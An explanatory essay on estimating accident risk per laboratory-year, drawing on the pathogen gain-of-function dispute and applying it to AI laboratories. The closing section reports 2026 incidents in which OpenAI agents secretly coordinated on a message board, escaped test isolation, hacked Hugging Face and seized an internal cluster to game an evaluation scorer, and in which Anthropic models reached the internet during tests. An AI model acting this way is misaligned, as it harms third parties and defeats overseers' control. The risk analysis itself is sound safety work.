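# Estimating the risk of accidents per laboratory-year in AI research

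## What a risk per laboratory-year measures

Risk per laboratory-year is the expected number of accidents of a given kind in one laboratory's work over one year. Ten laboratories working for five years make fifty laboratory-years. Biosafety researchers use the unit in their dispute over experiments on dangerous pathogens, in which a worker could catch an engineered virus and carry it out of the building. The same calculation can apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models and disclosed accidents of their own in 2026. The measure covers only accidents. Estimating the risk that a criminal misuses a released model, or that a spy steals one, requires different data.

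Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the chance of catastrophe per AI laboratory-year, so any such rate has to come from counts, comparisons and judgment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer, says its author knew of no major AI laboratory that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards. The institute favours a halt to building superintelligence.

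### How an AI laboratory can cause an accident

Three activities matter: training, testing before release, and internal use of unreleased models.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well at its tasks. Much of training now works by trial and error, with a reward for success. A model may learn to get around a restriction if that raises its score. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports this concern from inside the leading companies. If the model can run code or reach a network during training, this behavior can do damage before anyone has tested for it.

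Next, staff test what the model can do, including things they hope it never does, such as breaking into computers. They work in a sandbox, a test environment that should have no contact with the outside. To measure the model's abilities accurately, they may leave off protections that released products carry. In the tests behind its 2026 incidents, Anthropic used models that had been through safety training but ran them without the usual monitoring and without classifiers, the filter programs that normally block misuse. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

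The third activity, internal deployment, is the least visible. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models as those that carry out privileged tasks within a laboratory, and notes that developers increasingly rely on them for engineering and AI research. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 was used internally for roughly six months before its release, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview for six weeks or more. During such a period, a model may have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights, while few outsiders can examine it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) speculated, lacking outside evidence, that internal models may also have weaker protections than public products. By October 2026, Gioino (2026) had quoted two researchers,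 Alan Chan and Sam Manning, in *We can't trust them completely* as saying that laboratories had often not put internal safeguards in place.

### Incident, near miss, catastrophe

An incident is an unintended event in which a model or a laboratory's systems act outside their limits, regardless of how much harm results. An accidental release is an incident in which a model, its weights or its actions reach the outside world without the laboratory having decided to allow it. A safeguard is any measure that can stop an incident or limit its harm, such as isolation of the test environment, monitoring or human review. A near miss is an incident that does little harm but gets past some of the safeguards against serious harm.

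A catastrophe is harm above a stated threshold, and every figure has to include that threshold. The best-known threshold for AI, in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

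A hypothetical example shows how the details of an event determine which of these categories apply. A laboratory is testing an unreleased model's ability to find software flaws, and a technician has misconfigured the test environment's network. The model sends a request to an outside address, but a firewall blocks it, so the event is only an incident. If the firewall also fails and the request reaches a stranger's server, the event is also an accidental release. If the model then alters files on the server, but an engineer reading the logs stops the run within the hour and the owner restores a backup, the event is a near miss because monitoring worked after isolation failed.

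Now suppose the engineer is on holiday. The altered files pass into a software update that several hospitals install, nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $40 million. The harm is too large for a near miss but is only a twenty-fifth of California's money threshold. In a final version, the update reaches hundreds of hospitals and 60 patients are seriously injured, which makes the event a catastrophe by California's standard. The technician made the same mistake in every version, but the harm depended on who was reading the logs and whose server was affected. A record of harm alone is therefore a poor measure of how often a laboratory's protections fail.

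Official definitions classify the same events differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for events that cause actual harm. It classes near misses as "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. The first two versions of the invented case would be hazards, and the third would be an incident because altered files count as harm to property. California's narrower law requires laboratories to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the first four versions would probably go unreported. Two accurate counts of the same year can therefore differ widely, and a rate based on one definition does not apply under another.

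The threshold matters just as much for the most severe events. The blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Raising the threshold to 10% of humanity lowers the rate to 0.2% a year.

### From a rate to a probability

A rate, written λ, is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of risky activity over which someone counts them. Laboratory-years are one measure of exposure; test runs and hours of agent work are others. If N laboratories work for T years, the expected number of events is

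λNT

and the chance of at least one event is

1 − exp(−λNT),

where exp(x) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The second expression can be derived from the first by dividing each laboratory-year into n slices so short that two events almost never fall in the same one. Each slice then has about a λ/n chance of containing an event. If the nNT slices are independent, the chance that none contains an event is about (1 − λ/n)^(nNT), which approaches exp(−λNT) as n grows. The chance of at least one event is therefore 1 − exp(−λNT).

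The standard worked example comes from the pathogen debate. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) took a rate of two laboratory-acquired infections per 1,000 laboratory-years (λ = 0.002) and imagined ten laboratories working for ten years. That makes 100 laboratory-years and 0.2 expected infections. The chance of at least one infection is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%, which they rounded to "nearly 20%". This is slightly below 0.2 because the expected number counts every infection when there are several. The chance of exactly one infection is about 16%, and the chance of two or more is just under 2%.

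For small values, the expected number of infections and the chance of at least one are almost equal, and many writers simply multiply the rate by the exposure. The difference grows with exposure. At the same rate, 1,500 laboratory-years give three expected infections and a 95% chance of at least one. Here λ is the rate at which workers are infected, so estimating the chance of a pandemic also requires an estimate of how often such an infection spreads.

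### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a constant rate, independent events and similar laboratories. None of these assumptions is reliable for AI, and they fail in different ways with different consequences.

A constant rate is the least plausible assumption. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's engineers produced around eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May 2026 the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. If accidents increase in proportion to the work that models do, a laboratory-year in 2026 contains several times the exposure of one in 2024. The rate can also fall. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models in September 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Laboratories also respond to their own accidents.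 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects a model's attempt to escape a test environment and blocks it before it takes effect.

The calculation also works when the rate changes. Adding up the rates for each laboratory in each year gives a total that replaces λNT. If the rate in the example doubled to 0.004 after five years, the expected number of accidents would be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the chance of at least one would be about 26%. It is harder to estimate the rates for future years.

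Independence means that an event at one time and place makes another neither more nor less likely. Shared tools, suppliers and habits make events less independent. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet arose in evaluations built by the same outside partner. In an extreme version of the example, every infection comes from one fault common to all ten laboratories, so either all ten have an event or none does. If the fault strikes at a rate of 0.002 a year, the expected number of events over ten years is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one falls from 18% to about 2%, and when the fault does strike, it causes ten events at once. A long record without events is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks if the laboratories share a weak point.

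Events can also depend on earlier ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing, where attackers learn from a hundred failures before the next attempt, so a model that treats the attempts as independent and identical underestimates the chance of an eventual success. These attackers are people with bad intentions, but an AI agent that tries one route after another around an obstacle within a single run resembles them more than it resembles a valve that sticks at random.

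Differences between laboratories affect the group total less than one might expect. Suppose nine of the ten laboratories have a rate of 0.001 and the tenth has a rate of 0.011. The average is still 0.002 and the chance for the group is still 18%, but more than half of the expected events now come from the tenth laboratory. Errors arise when someone applies the average to a particular laboratory, or extends the record of laboratories that publish their incidents to those that do not. Lipsitch and Galvani had a version of this problem because their rate came from the United States and, as they noted, standards and enforcement in high-containment laboratories vary around the world.

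### Expected harm, and why the year is the unit

A rate measures how often events happen but not how much harm they do. Expected harm per laboratory-year is the rate of each kind of event multiplied by the harm it does, summed over all kinds of event. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) estimates that a laboratory-year of work on virulent, transmissible influenza has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of killing between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

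The sum often depends almost entirely on its rarest term. For example, an AI laboratory might have a minor incident every year costing $100,000, a serious one every hundred years costing $50 million, and a catastrophe every ten thousand years costing $100 billion. The yearly contributions are $100,000, $500,000 and $10 million. About 94% of the expected harm comes from an event that no one at the laboratory is ever likely to see, so its accounts would contain almost no evidence of that risk. The total also doesn't determine whether a risk is acceptable. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one worker and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing 10,000 townspeople have the same expected deaths, but industries treat them differently. MIRI's engineer describes how refineries give mass-casualty scenarios longer assessments and several redundant layers of protection.

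Engineers usually state risk per year because a probability without a period has no fixed meaning. A 10% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a steady rate of about 0.1% a year if the period is "this century" and about 1% a year if it is ten years. Forecasts about AI cover different periods. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* forecasts some outcomes by 2031, others by 2035 and others per five-year period. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covers a survey of 272 experts whose headline figure is a one-in-five chance over five years that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. If p is the chance over T years and the rate is steady, the yearly rate is −ln(1 − p)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm, so one in five over five years becomes about 4.5% a year. This figure covers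 the whole world and includes deliberate use, so dividing it by the number of laboratories would not give an accident rate.

If the period is fixed, an AI laboratory's figure could be compared with those of older industries. Touzet and colleagues count such comparisons among the advantages of quantifying risk, but warn that people trust a number too readily when it looks precise. MIRI's engineer puts the highest yearly risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. For crewed spaceflight, NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew per mission, which at four missions a year comes to about 1.5% annually, some 150 times the refinery's figure. The engineer's essay also gives a 5–10% chance of human extinction from AI, taken from a 2023 survey of experts. That figure cannot yet be compared with the others because,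 as the engineer concedes, it is a total for the entire field and not the annual risk of any one project.

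## The pathogen-laboratory estimates and the dispute over them

Biosafety researchers developed the calculation during an argument about influenza experiments on ferrets. In 2012 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, described H5N1 bird flu viruses they had altered so that they spread between ferrets through the air. Natural H5N1 has killed close to 60% of the people known to have caught it. Virologists regard spread among ferrets as an imperfect guide to spread among people. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding, pending a risk assessment, for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Critics and defenders of the experiments soon published their own assessments.

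Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. At level 3 (BSL-3), the rooms are separated from other work areas, have double-door entry, and keep their air pressure low so that air leaks in rather than out. The ferret experiments usually take place at BSL-3 with added precautions, often written BSL-3+.

### From four infections to an expected death toll

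Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches an engineered virus by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world and by the number of people a pandemic would kill. They offered the calculation to illustrate what an official assessment should do in more detail.

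The first quantity came from reports that US laboratories sent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about accidents with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as especially dangerous. From 2004 to 2010, an average of 292 registered laboratories worked with these agents, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years. They reported 11 infections, four of them in BSL-3 laboratories. Dividing the four BSL-3 infections by 2,044 laboratory-years gives about 0.002, or 0.2% per laboratory-year.

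Lipsitch and Inglesby called this a lower limit because the four infections come from BSL-3 alone, while the 2,044 laboratory-years also include BSL-2 and BSL-4. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, reached the same 0.2% and reported that the CDC had not supplied the BSL-3 figure when they asked for it. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only four infections. The usual 95% confidence interval for four events is about one to ten, which corresponds to a rate between 0.05% and 0.5%.

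A second record comes from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours to a full-time year, that is about 317 person-years, so each full-time worker had roughly a 1% chance of infection per year.

For the chance of worldwide spread, Lipsitch and Inglesby used a range of 5% to 60%. It came partly from simple branching models, in which each case infects a random number of others and the chain may die out by luck. Multiplying gives

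0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%,

so they put the chance of starting a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. The NIAID record gives 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker-year.

Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% of the people it infected, if it were much weakened, and 60%, if it were as deadly as natural H5N1. In a population of 7 billion, the low values give about 17 million deaths and the high values give 1.6 billion. The article instead reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, and an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The 2015 erratum gave a range of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths, which is closer to the results calculated from the article's inputs.

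They also said the figures might be too high, because BSL-3+ laboratories may be safer than ordinary BSL-3 ones, vaccines and antiviral drugs may stop some infections, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. The figures might also be too low, because the denominator was too large and the research might move to countries with weaker standards.

### How likely an infection is to spread

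Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) did the most detailed work on the second step in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. They simulated the infection of one laboratory worker in a computer model of the Dutch population, with its households, schools and workplaces. The result depended mostly on R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If the authorities did nothing, an outbreak followed in about 25% of runs at an R₀ of 1.1 and in more than 80% at an R₀ above 2. Past influenza pandemics had R₀ values of roughly 1.3 to 2.

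The model then also included household quarantine, contact tracing and the closure of most schools within 30 kilometres. At an R₀ below 1.5, these measures cut the chance of an outbreak to less than 10%, and most of the remaining outbreaks came from infections that nobody had noticed. For more transmissible viruses, an escape went entirely undetected in about 5% of runs if the authorities identified 60% of the infected close contacts, and in about 15% if they identified 40%.

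None of the 11 infections in the US record passed to a second person. If each had carried a 60% chance of spreading, the chance that none would spread would be about 1 in 24,000. With a 10% chance each, it would be about 31%. But none of the 11 involved a virus, so they provide little evidence about an estimate for influenza.

### Fouchier's estimate for one laboratory

In January 2015 Fouchier objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that average US figures ignored the kind of pathogen and the precautions in the laboratories that did this work. Staff at Erasmus MC handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight boxes, whereas an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory uses open-fronted cabinets. They worked in pairs when handling animals, were vaccinated against the strain under study, and took antiviral drugs after any possible exposure.

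Fouchier used the same CDC reports but counted people. About 10,000 people a year had access to select agents, which makes 70,000 person-years over the seven years. Since no infection was viral, he put the rate at less than 1 in 70,000 per person-year. He then reduced it three times. He assumed that the equipment, training and pair-working cut the risk at least tenfold. Vaccination, at 65% effectiveness, left 35% of what remained, and drugs, at 80%, left a fifth of that:

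1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million per person-year.

Ten people had access to the facility, so he expected less than one infection in a million years.

He reduced the critics' 5% to 60% chance of spread in the same way. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would reduce the worker's contacts from about 100 people to one or none, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. That left 0.00025% to 0.003%. Combining the two stages, he expected an infection to spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years.

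Fouchier also judged the natural threat to be orders of magnitude greater than the threat from the research, because a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infection, while natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. The critics' figures partly support this. Ten laboratories, each with a yearly risk of 0.01% to 0.1%, would have a combined yearly risk of 0.1% to 1%, compared with about 3.3% for a natural pandemic. At the high end, the research would add almost a third to the natural risk.

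The one disputed case in the historical record is a strain of H1N1 influenza that appeared in 1977 and circulated until 2009. Lipsitch and Galvani wrote that it probably came from a laboratory accident, and Klotz and Sylvester listed it among known escapes. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened and that, in any case, containment in 1977 was limited. Research has therefore caused either one influenza pandemic or none.

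### The critics' answer

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby first objected that Fouchier had removed bacterial infections from the numerator but kept the laboratory-years of bacterial work in the denominator. They knew of no evidence that bacteriology laboratories have more accidents than virology laboratories. Observing zero infections also does not show that the rate is below one divided by the number of laboratory-years. By the standard rule, the 95% interval extends to three divided by that number, in this case 3/2,044, or about 0.15% per laboratory-year. That is close to the 0.2% Fouchier was trying to replace, and the limit would be higher if the calculation used only viral BSL-3 work. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that viral infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the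 United Kingdom.

They also objected to counting people with access, because some of those people seldom enter the laboratory. The CDC reports give one BSL-3 infection per 17,500 person-years of access, while the NIAID record gives one per 106 person-years of actual work, a rate about 165 times higher. For ten full-time workers, the NIAID rate would mean an infection about every ten years. Part of the gap may reflect better practice after 2003, but the two rates cannot substitute for each other even though both are "per worker".

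Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that special equipment deserved some credit but called the factor of ten for precautions arbitrary. They thought Fouchier had counted vaccines and drugs twice, since many workers in the US record already had them and the 0.2% was largely a rate of infections that occurred despite them. A new strain might also resist both vaccines and drugs, and nobody could know whether it would before making it.

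Their most damaging objection is that a mistake in one laboratory can cause an accident in another. In three incidents at CDC laboratories in 2014, staff sent material out of BSL-3 containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. In two cases they thought they had inactivated anthrax or Ebola, and in the third they did not know that a flu sample contained H5N1. Using airtight boxes and vaccinating staff in the first laboratory cannot protect people in the laboratory that receives the material.

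Quarantine has a similar limit because it works only when somebody notices the exposure. If 5% of infections go unnoticed, even perfect quarantine can reduce the chance of spread by at most a factor of 20. If 15% go unnoticed, the limit is about seven. Fouchier had assumed a factor of 100 for quarantine, and another factor of 100 for vaccines and drugs together. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated from clinical data that vaccines and drugs would make a treated worker five to eight times less infectious.

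They also noticed a conflict with the original case for the experiments. Fouchier and Kawaoka had justified the work by saying that spread among ferrets helps predict spread among people. If ferret-adapted viruses are mild in humans, the experiments are safer, but their results are less useful for spotting the next pandemic.

Finally, they argued, following the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues, that when a calculation gives an extremely small probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than its result. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier made a serious mistake, and that the true risk in that case is 0.01% per laboratory-year, the critics' lowest figure. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year, which is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that he made a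 mistake.

In April, Fouchier (2015) conceded in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* that the tenfold credit was an assumption that needed further analysis and that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu strains. He did not accept that the CDC incidents affected his figures, since none of them had infected anyone.

### Where the disagreement comes from

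The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Both were calculated by multiplying inputs, so the gap can be divided among those inputs. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows how much each change in an input lowers the result.

| Input | Estimate from US records, 2014 | Estimate for the Rotterdam laboratory, 2015 | Lowers the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
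| Records used | 4 BSL-3 infections, none viral | Viral infections only: fewer than 1 | 4 |
| Unit of counting | Laboratory-years, with about 34 people per laboratory | Person-years, for 10 people | 3.4 |
| Credit for extra precautions against infection | None | Equipment and training (10), vaccination (2.9), drugs (5) | 143 |
| Chance of spread | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003%, after reduced shedding (100), quarantine (100) and ferret adaptation (2) | 20,000 |
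| Chance of a spreading infection per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.00000000025% to 0.000000003% | About 40 million |

Credit for precautions, at both stages, accounts for a factor of about 1.4 million in the disagreement, while the choice of records and units, which takes up much of the published argument, accounts for a factor of only 14. Better accident statistics would therefore have left most of the disagreement in place. Neither side had measurements of how well the precautions work or how often accidents bypass all of them at once. Fouchier acknowledged that no exact figures existed for individual precautions.

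The same split explains a confusing exchange over expected deaths. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, argued that the research was unacceptable even at Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year. With a 10% chance of spread and 140 million deaths in a pandemic, that rate gives 14 expected deaths per laboratory each year. But Klotz had used Fouchier's infection rate without his estimate of the chance of spread. Fouchier's highest figure for spread, 0.003%, gives about 0.004 expected deaths. Fouchier complained that Klotz gave no reason for departing from his figure.

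Klotz's argument about the whole field was stronger. For 30 laboratories over ten years, the chance of at least one infection escaping into the community is 45% at the CDC-derived rate, 5.8% if stricter practice makes the laboratories ten times safer, and 0.03% if they all match Fouchier's estimate. Klotz thought it very unlikely that all of them would. Fouchier replied that only "just over a handful" of laboratories did such work and that all took rigorous precautions.

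### Official assessments

Official estimates also varied widely. The Department of Homeland Security assessed the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, an animal-disease laboratory planned for Kansas. According to Klotz and Sylvester, the department's first study implied a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection during the building's 50-year life, or about 2.4% a year. A revised study put the 50-year risk at 0.11%, which reduced the yearly figure by a factor of about 1,100. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, rejected the revised study, saying it rested on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates".

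Klotz and Sylvester sided with the committee because it had no stake in the outcome, and they used the 2.4% for a worst case. At that rate, ten laboratories would have a 91% chance of at least one escape over ten years. If an escape has a 30% chance of leading to a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic is 27%. This figure comes from applying a rate for a livestock virus in one building to human influenza in ten laboratories, so it is much weaker evidence than their 18% for at least one escape, which comes from the CDC reports.

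The assessment that the funding pause had called for appeared in December 2015. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that the National Institutes of Health had given the $1.1 million contract to Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis firm. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, the principal investigator, Casagrande (2016), described the study as comparative, meaning that it measured how much riskier work on modified viruses was than work on natural ones. Comparison avoids part of the dispute, because an unknown accident rate that applies equally to both kinds of work cancels out. However, the study was therefore not designed mainly to estimate an absolute yearly risk.

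An absolute figure from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) nonetheless circulates. The paper draws on the Gryphon report for a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in this type of US research causes a global pandemic. It doubles that figure to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon had judged about as serious as accidents, and multiplies by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide, or 0.008% to 0.4% without deliberate misuse.

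These are risks for a country or the world, so comparing them with a laboratory-year figure requires knowing how many laboratories they cover. As an illustration, Klotz counted 15 laboratories under the US funding pause. If the risk is divided evenly among 15 laboratories, Gryphon's range becomes about 0.0001% to 0.007% per laboratory-year. Its upper end is slightly below the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, and its lower end is still tens of thousands of times Fouchier's highest figure. The count of 15 is uncertain, and Gryphon's study also covered coronaviruses, so the result is only a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate.

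### What accident records add

Later reviews collected many more accidents but did not settle the rate. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found 309 cases, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, report that the review associated 69.3% of the cases with procedural errors by staff. A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 human cases between 2000 and 2024. Three more years can hardly explain more than twice as many cases, so much of the increase probably comes from a wider search.

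These counts have no matching figure for laboratory-years. Garbuglia and colleagues note that many countries do not require laboratories to report accidents and that no complete international register of high-containment laboratories exists. Even for BSL-4 laboratories, the most conspicuous kind, published totals differ (43, 69 and 110). Dividing 309 by any of these totals would give a meaningless rate. The share of accidents due to procedural error is more useful, but it too covers only accidents that someone detected, explained and published. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite an earlier review in which most infections had no identifiable direct cause.

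Individual cases show why it is hard to treat accidents as independent and similar. Garbuglia and colleagues describe six SARS infections from high-containment laboratories after the 2003 epidemic, four of which came from the same laboratory in China. In 2019 a veterinary institute in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria drifted into the surrounding area. Health officials had counted 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020. A tally of accidents would include the Lanzhou leak as one event, the same as a technician pricking a finger.

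In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of adding routine testing to laboratory precautions. They simulated a community of 1,000 people, including 20 laboratory workers, one of whom was infected with a virus resembling the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of 192 combinations of testing frequency, test accuracy and delay before isolation. Without routine testing, at least 50 people caught the virus within 100 days in 42% of runs.

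Testing the laboratory staff weekly reduced this to 30% under pessimistic assumptions (a test that finds half of infections at best, and a two-day delay) and to 20% under optimistic ones (80% and one day). Testing five times a week reduced it to 19% and 12% respectively. Each extra day of delay raised the odds of an outbreak by about 15%. The model assumes no false positives, but in practice a laboratory might test less often because of them.

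Screening affects only what happens after a worker catches a virus, not how often workers catch one. At 0.2% infections per laboratory-year, it would reduce the chance of an outbreak of this size from about 0.08% to between 0.02% and 0.06%. The largest reduction in these scenarios is by a factor of 3.5. Cohen and colleagues modelled a different virus, and quarantine after a known exposure is a different measure from testing for unknown infections. Even so, a seemingly strong precaution reduced the risk in simulation by far less than the factors of 100 that Fouchier assumed.

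### How far the comparison with AI laboratories goes

Accidental releases are rare in both fields relative to the amount of work, so the counts are small. The 0.2% figure is based on four BSL-3 infections, and Anthropic also had four cases of models reaching the open internet. Both counts therefore have the same statistical uncertainty, with the top of the interval about ten times the bottom. Anthropic's four cases involved the same outside partner, so they may represent a single fault, like the four SARS infections from one laboratory.

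Procedural error also plays a similar part in both fields. CDC staff sent out dangerous samples that they believed were harmless, and Anthropic ran its tests in an environment that it believed was closed. Strong containment hardly helps when people are wrong about what is inside it or whether they are using it. An AI company that multiplies the success rates of its safeguards could therefore make the mistake that Lipsitch and Inglesby found in Fouchier's estimate. Both kinds of laboratory also make things whose properties they learn only by testing them. Virologists cannot be sure that a vaccine works against a strain that does not yet exist, just as AI developers cannot be sure what an unfinished model will be able to do.

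The comparison is weakest at the second step, the chance of spread. Influenza passes from person to person over days, and past pandemics give a range for R₀. A model spreads only if someone or something copies its weights to another computer powerful enough to run them. The copy would be exact and could take minutes or hours, with no incubation period or immune population to slow it down. There is no record from which to estimate an equivalent of the 5% to 60% range. In some ways, AI accidents are easier to contain. A developer can shut down a model running on its own computers and search logs for incidents it missed at the time, whereas an infected worker may never learn how the infection happened.

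Unlike a virus, an AI agent may also look for a way out. A biosafety engineer has some reason to multiply the failure rates of the glove, the air filter and the vaccine, because whether a glove tears doesn't depend on the strain inside the box. But an AI agent that searches for openings and gets past one safeguard is more likely than average to get past the next, so its chance of defeating three safeguards may be much higher than the product of their separately measured failure rates.

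The hazard changes faster in AI research than in pathogen laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby could use accident reports from 2004 to 2010 in a 2014 article because containment rooms and the pathogens inside them had changed little. Seven years of AI records would begin in 2019, when language models wrote short passages of text and could not operate a computer on their own. Most of those laboratory-years would be of almost no use for estimating the risk from an agent that writes and runs code for hours. An AI accident rate therefore has to come from a short recent period with few events, and it goes out of date as soon as the models change.

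## Which events in AI laboratories count

Most of the recent events that could be used to estimate an AI accident rate happened in 2026. In some, a model reached outside computers from a test that staff believed was isolated. In others, a model with permission to use the web took an unwanted action on a live site. Laboratories also made training mistakes that taught models something unintended, and published files they meant to keep private. These kinds of events differ in their causes and exposure, so a single total would be hard to interpret.

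### Failures of isolation in testing

The largest case began at OpenAI in the spring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign came on 12 May during training, when an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, running code as it goes) left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. The agents were supposed to work separately, many of them without internet access, but on 26 May one reached the internet through the same store. An internal team noticed both the messaging and the internet access late that month. On 4 July heavy use by the agents took the store down. The leaders who handled the outage did not know that the agents had a message board. Engineers rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports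 that the company missed several such signs.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. They were taking a test of how well models exploit software flaws, and many had been given tasks with no solution. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the two events the next day, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. It reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

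METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records with Redwood Research, a research firm. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, to get credit for tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already got the answer by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

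The figure of 700 covers only part of the event. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look at the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier activity in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, starting on 23 July. Within a day it had found three cases, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did.

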